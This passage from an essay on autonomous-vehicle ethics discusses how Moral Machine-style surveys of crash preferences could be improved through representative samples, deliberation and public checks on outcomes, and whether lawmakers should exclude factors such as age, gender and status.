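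A ban on weighing personal features also doesn't guarantee that people face equal danger. A planner can work without using age while its pedestrian detector misses more children than adults. The ban still allows a car to slow down outside a school. Children are more likely to run into the road, and slowing down for that reason helps prevent a crash without choosing who would be hit in one.

### What would narrow the disagreement

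Better samples would settle some of the factual questions. Awad and colleagues explain that testing nine factors on representative samples in hundreds of countries would be nearly impossible, and they hope governments will organise public consultations instead. Smaller experiments can choose their participants more carefully. *Trust in Moral Machines* (Teychenié, Cloarec and Meyer-Waarden, 2026) used balanced samples of 300 people in each of the United States, Mexico and China to test how a car's moral programming and other factors affect people's trust in it.

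In *Hands Off the Wheel, Hands Off the Choice?* (2026), 1,032 South Koreans chose between cars that differed in ethical programming, overall safety, and who would be liable for an accident. This more realistic choice is a better way to study what people would buy than asking about the crash rule alone, since a buyer might accept an unwelcome rule in a car that hardly ever crashes.

Giving people time and information would help separate considered views from first reactions. Bertheau and colleagues told participants to answer from gut instinct, which suits a study of brain activity but is a poor way to set policy. A consultation could show people the example of the mother and child, or tell them how often detectors mistake one kind of pedestrian for another, and then let them revise their answers. *Goodness behind a wheel* describes support for a "hybrid" method that combines ordinary people's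 intuitions with expert judgement. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* similarly treats public attitudes as a starting point to be tested against moral principles.

People should also see what a car would do with their answers. *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions* builds a formula from people's choices and proposes to check whether the public finds the resulting decisions acceptable, alongside legal oversight. Such a check might have caught the preference for high-status people, which the Moral Machine's visitors expressed in their choices but rejected when they saw it on a slider.

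Someone must still decide which preferences may count, and researchers already do so when they prepare the data. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* reanalysed the Moral Machine's answers but left out gender, fitness and social status, because the moral theories it was testing do not distinguish between people on those grounds. A legislature could make the same decision openly, as Germany's did. This would also make the surveys easier, because leaving out age, gender, fitness and status would reduce the Moral Machine's nine factors to five, few enough to test on a representative sample of ordinary size.
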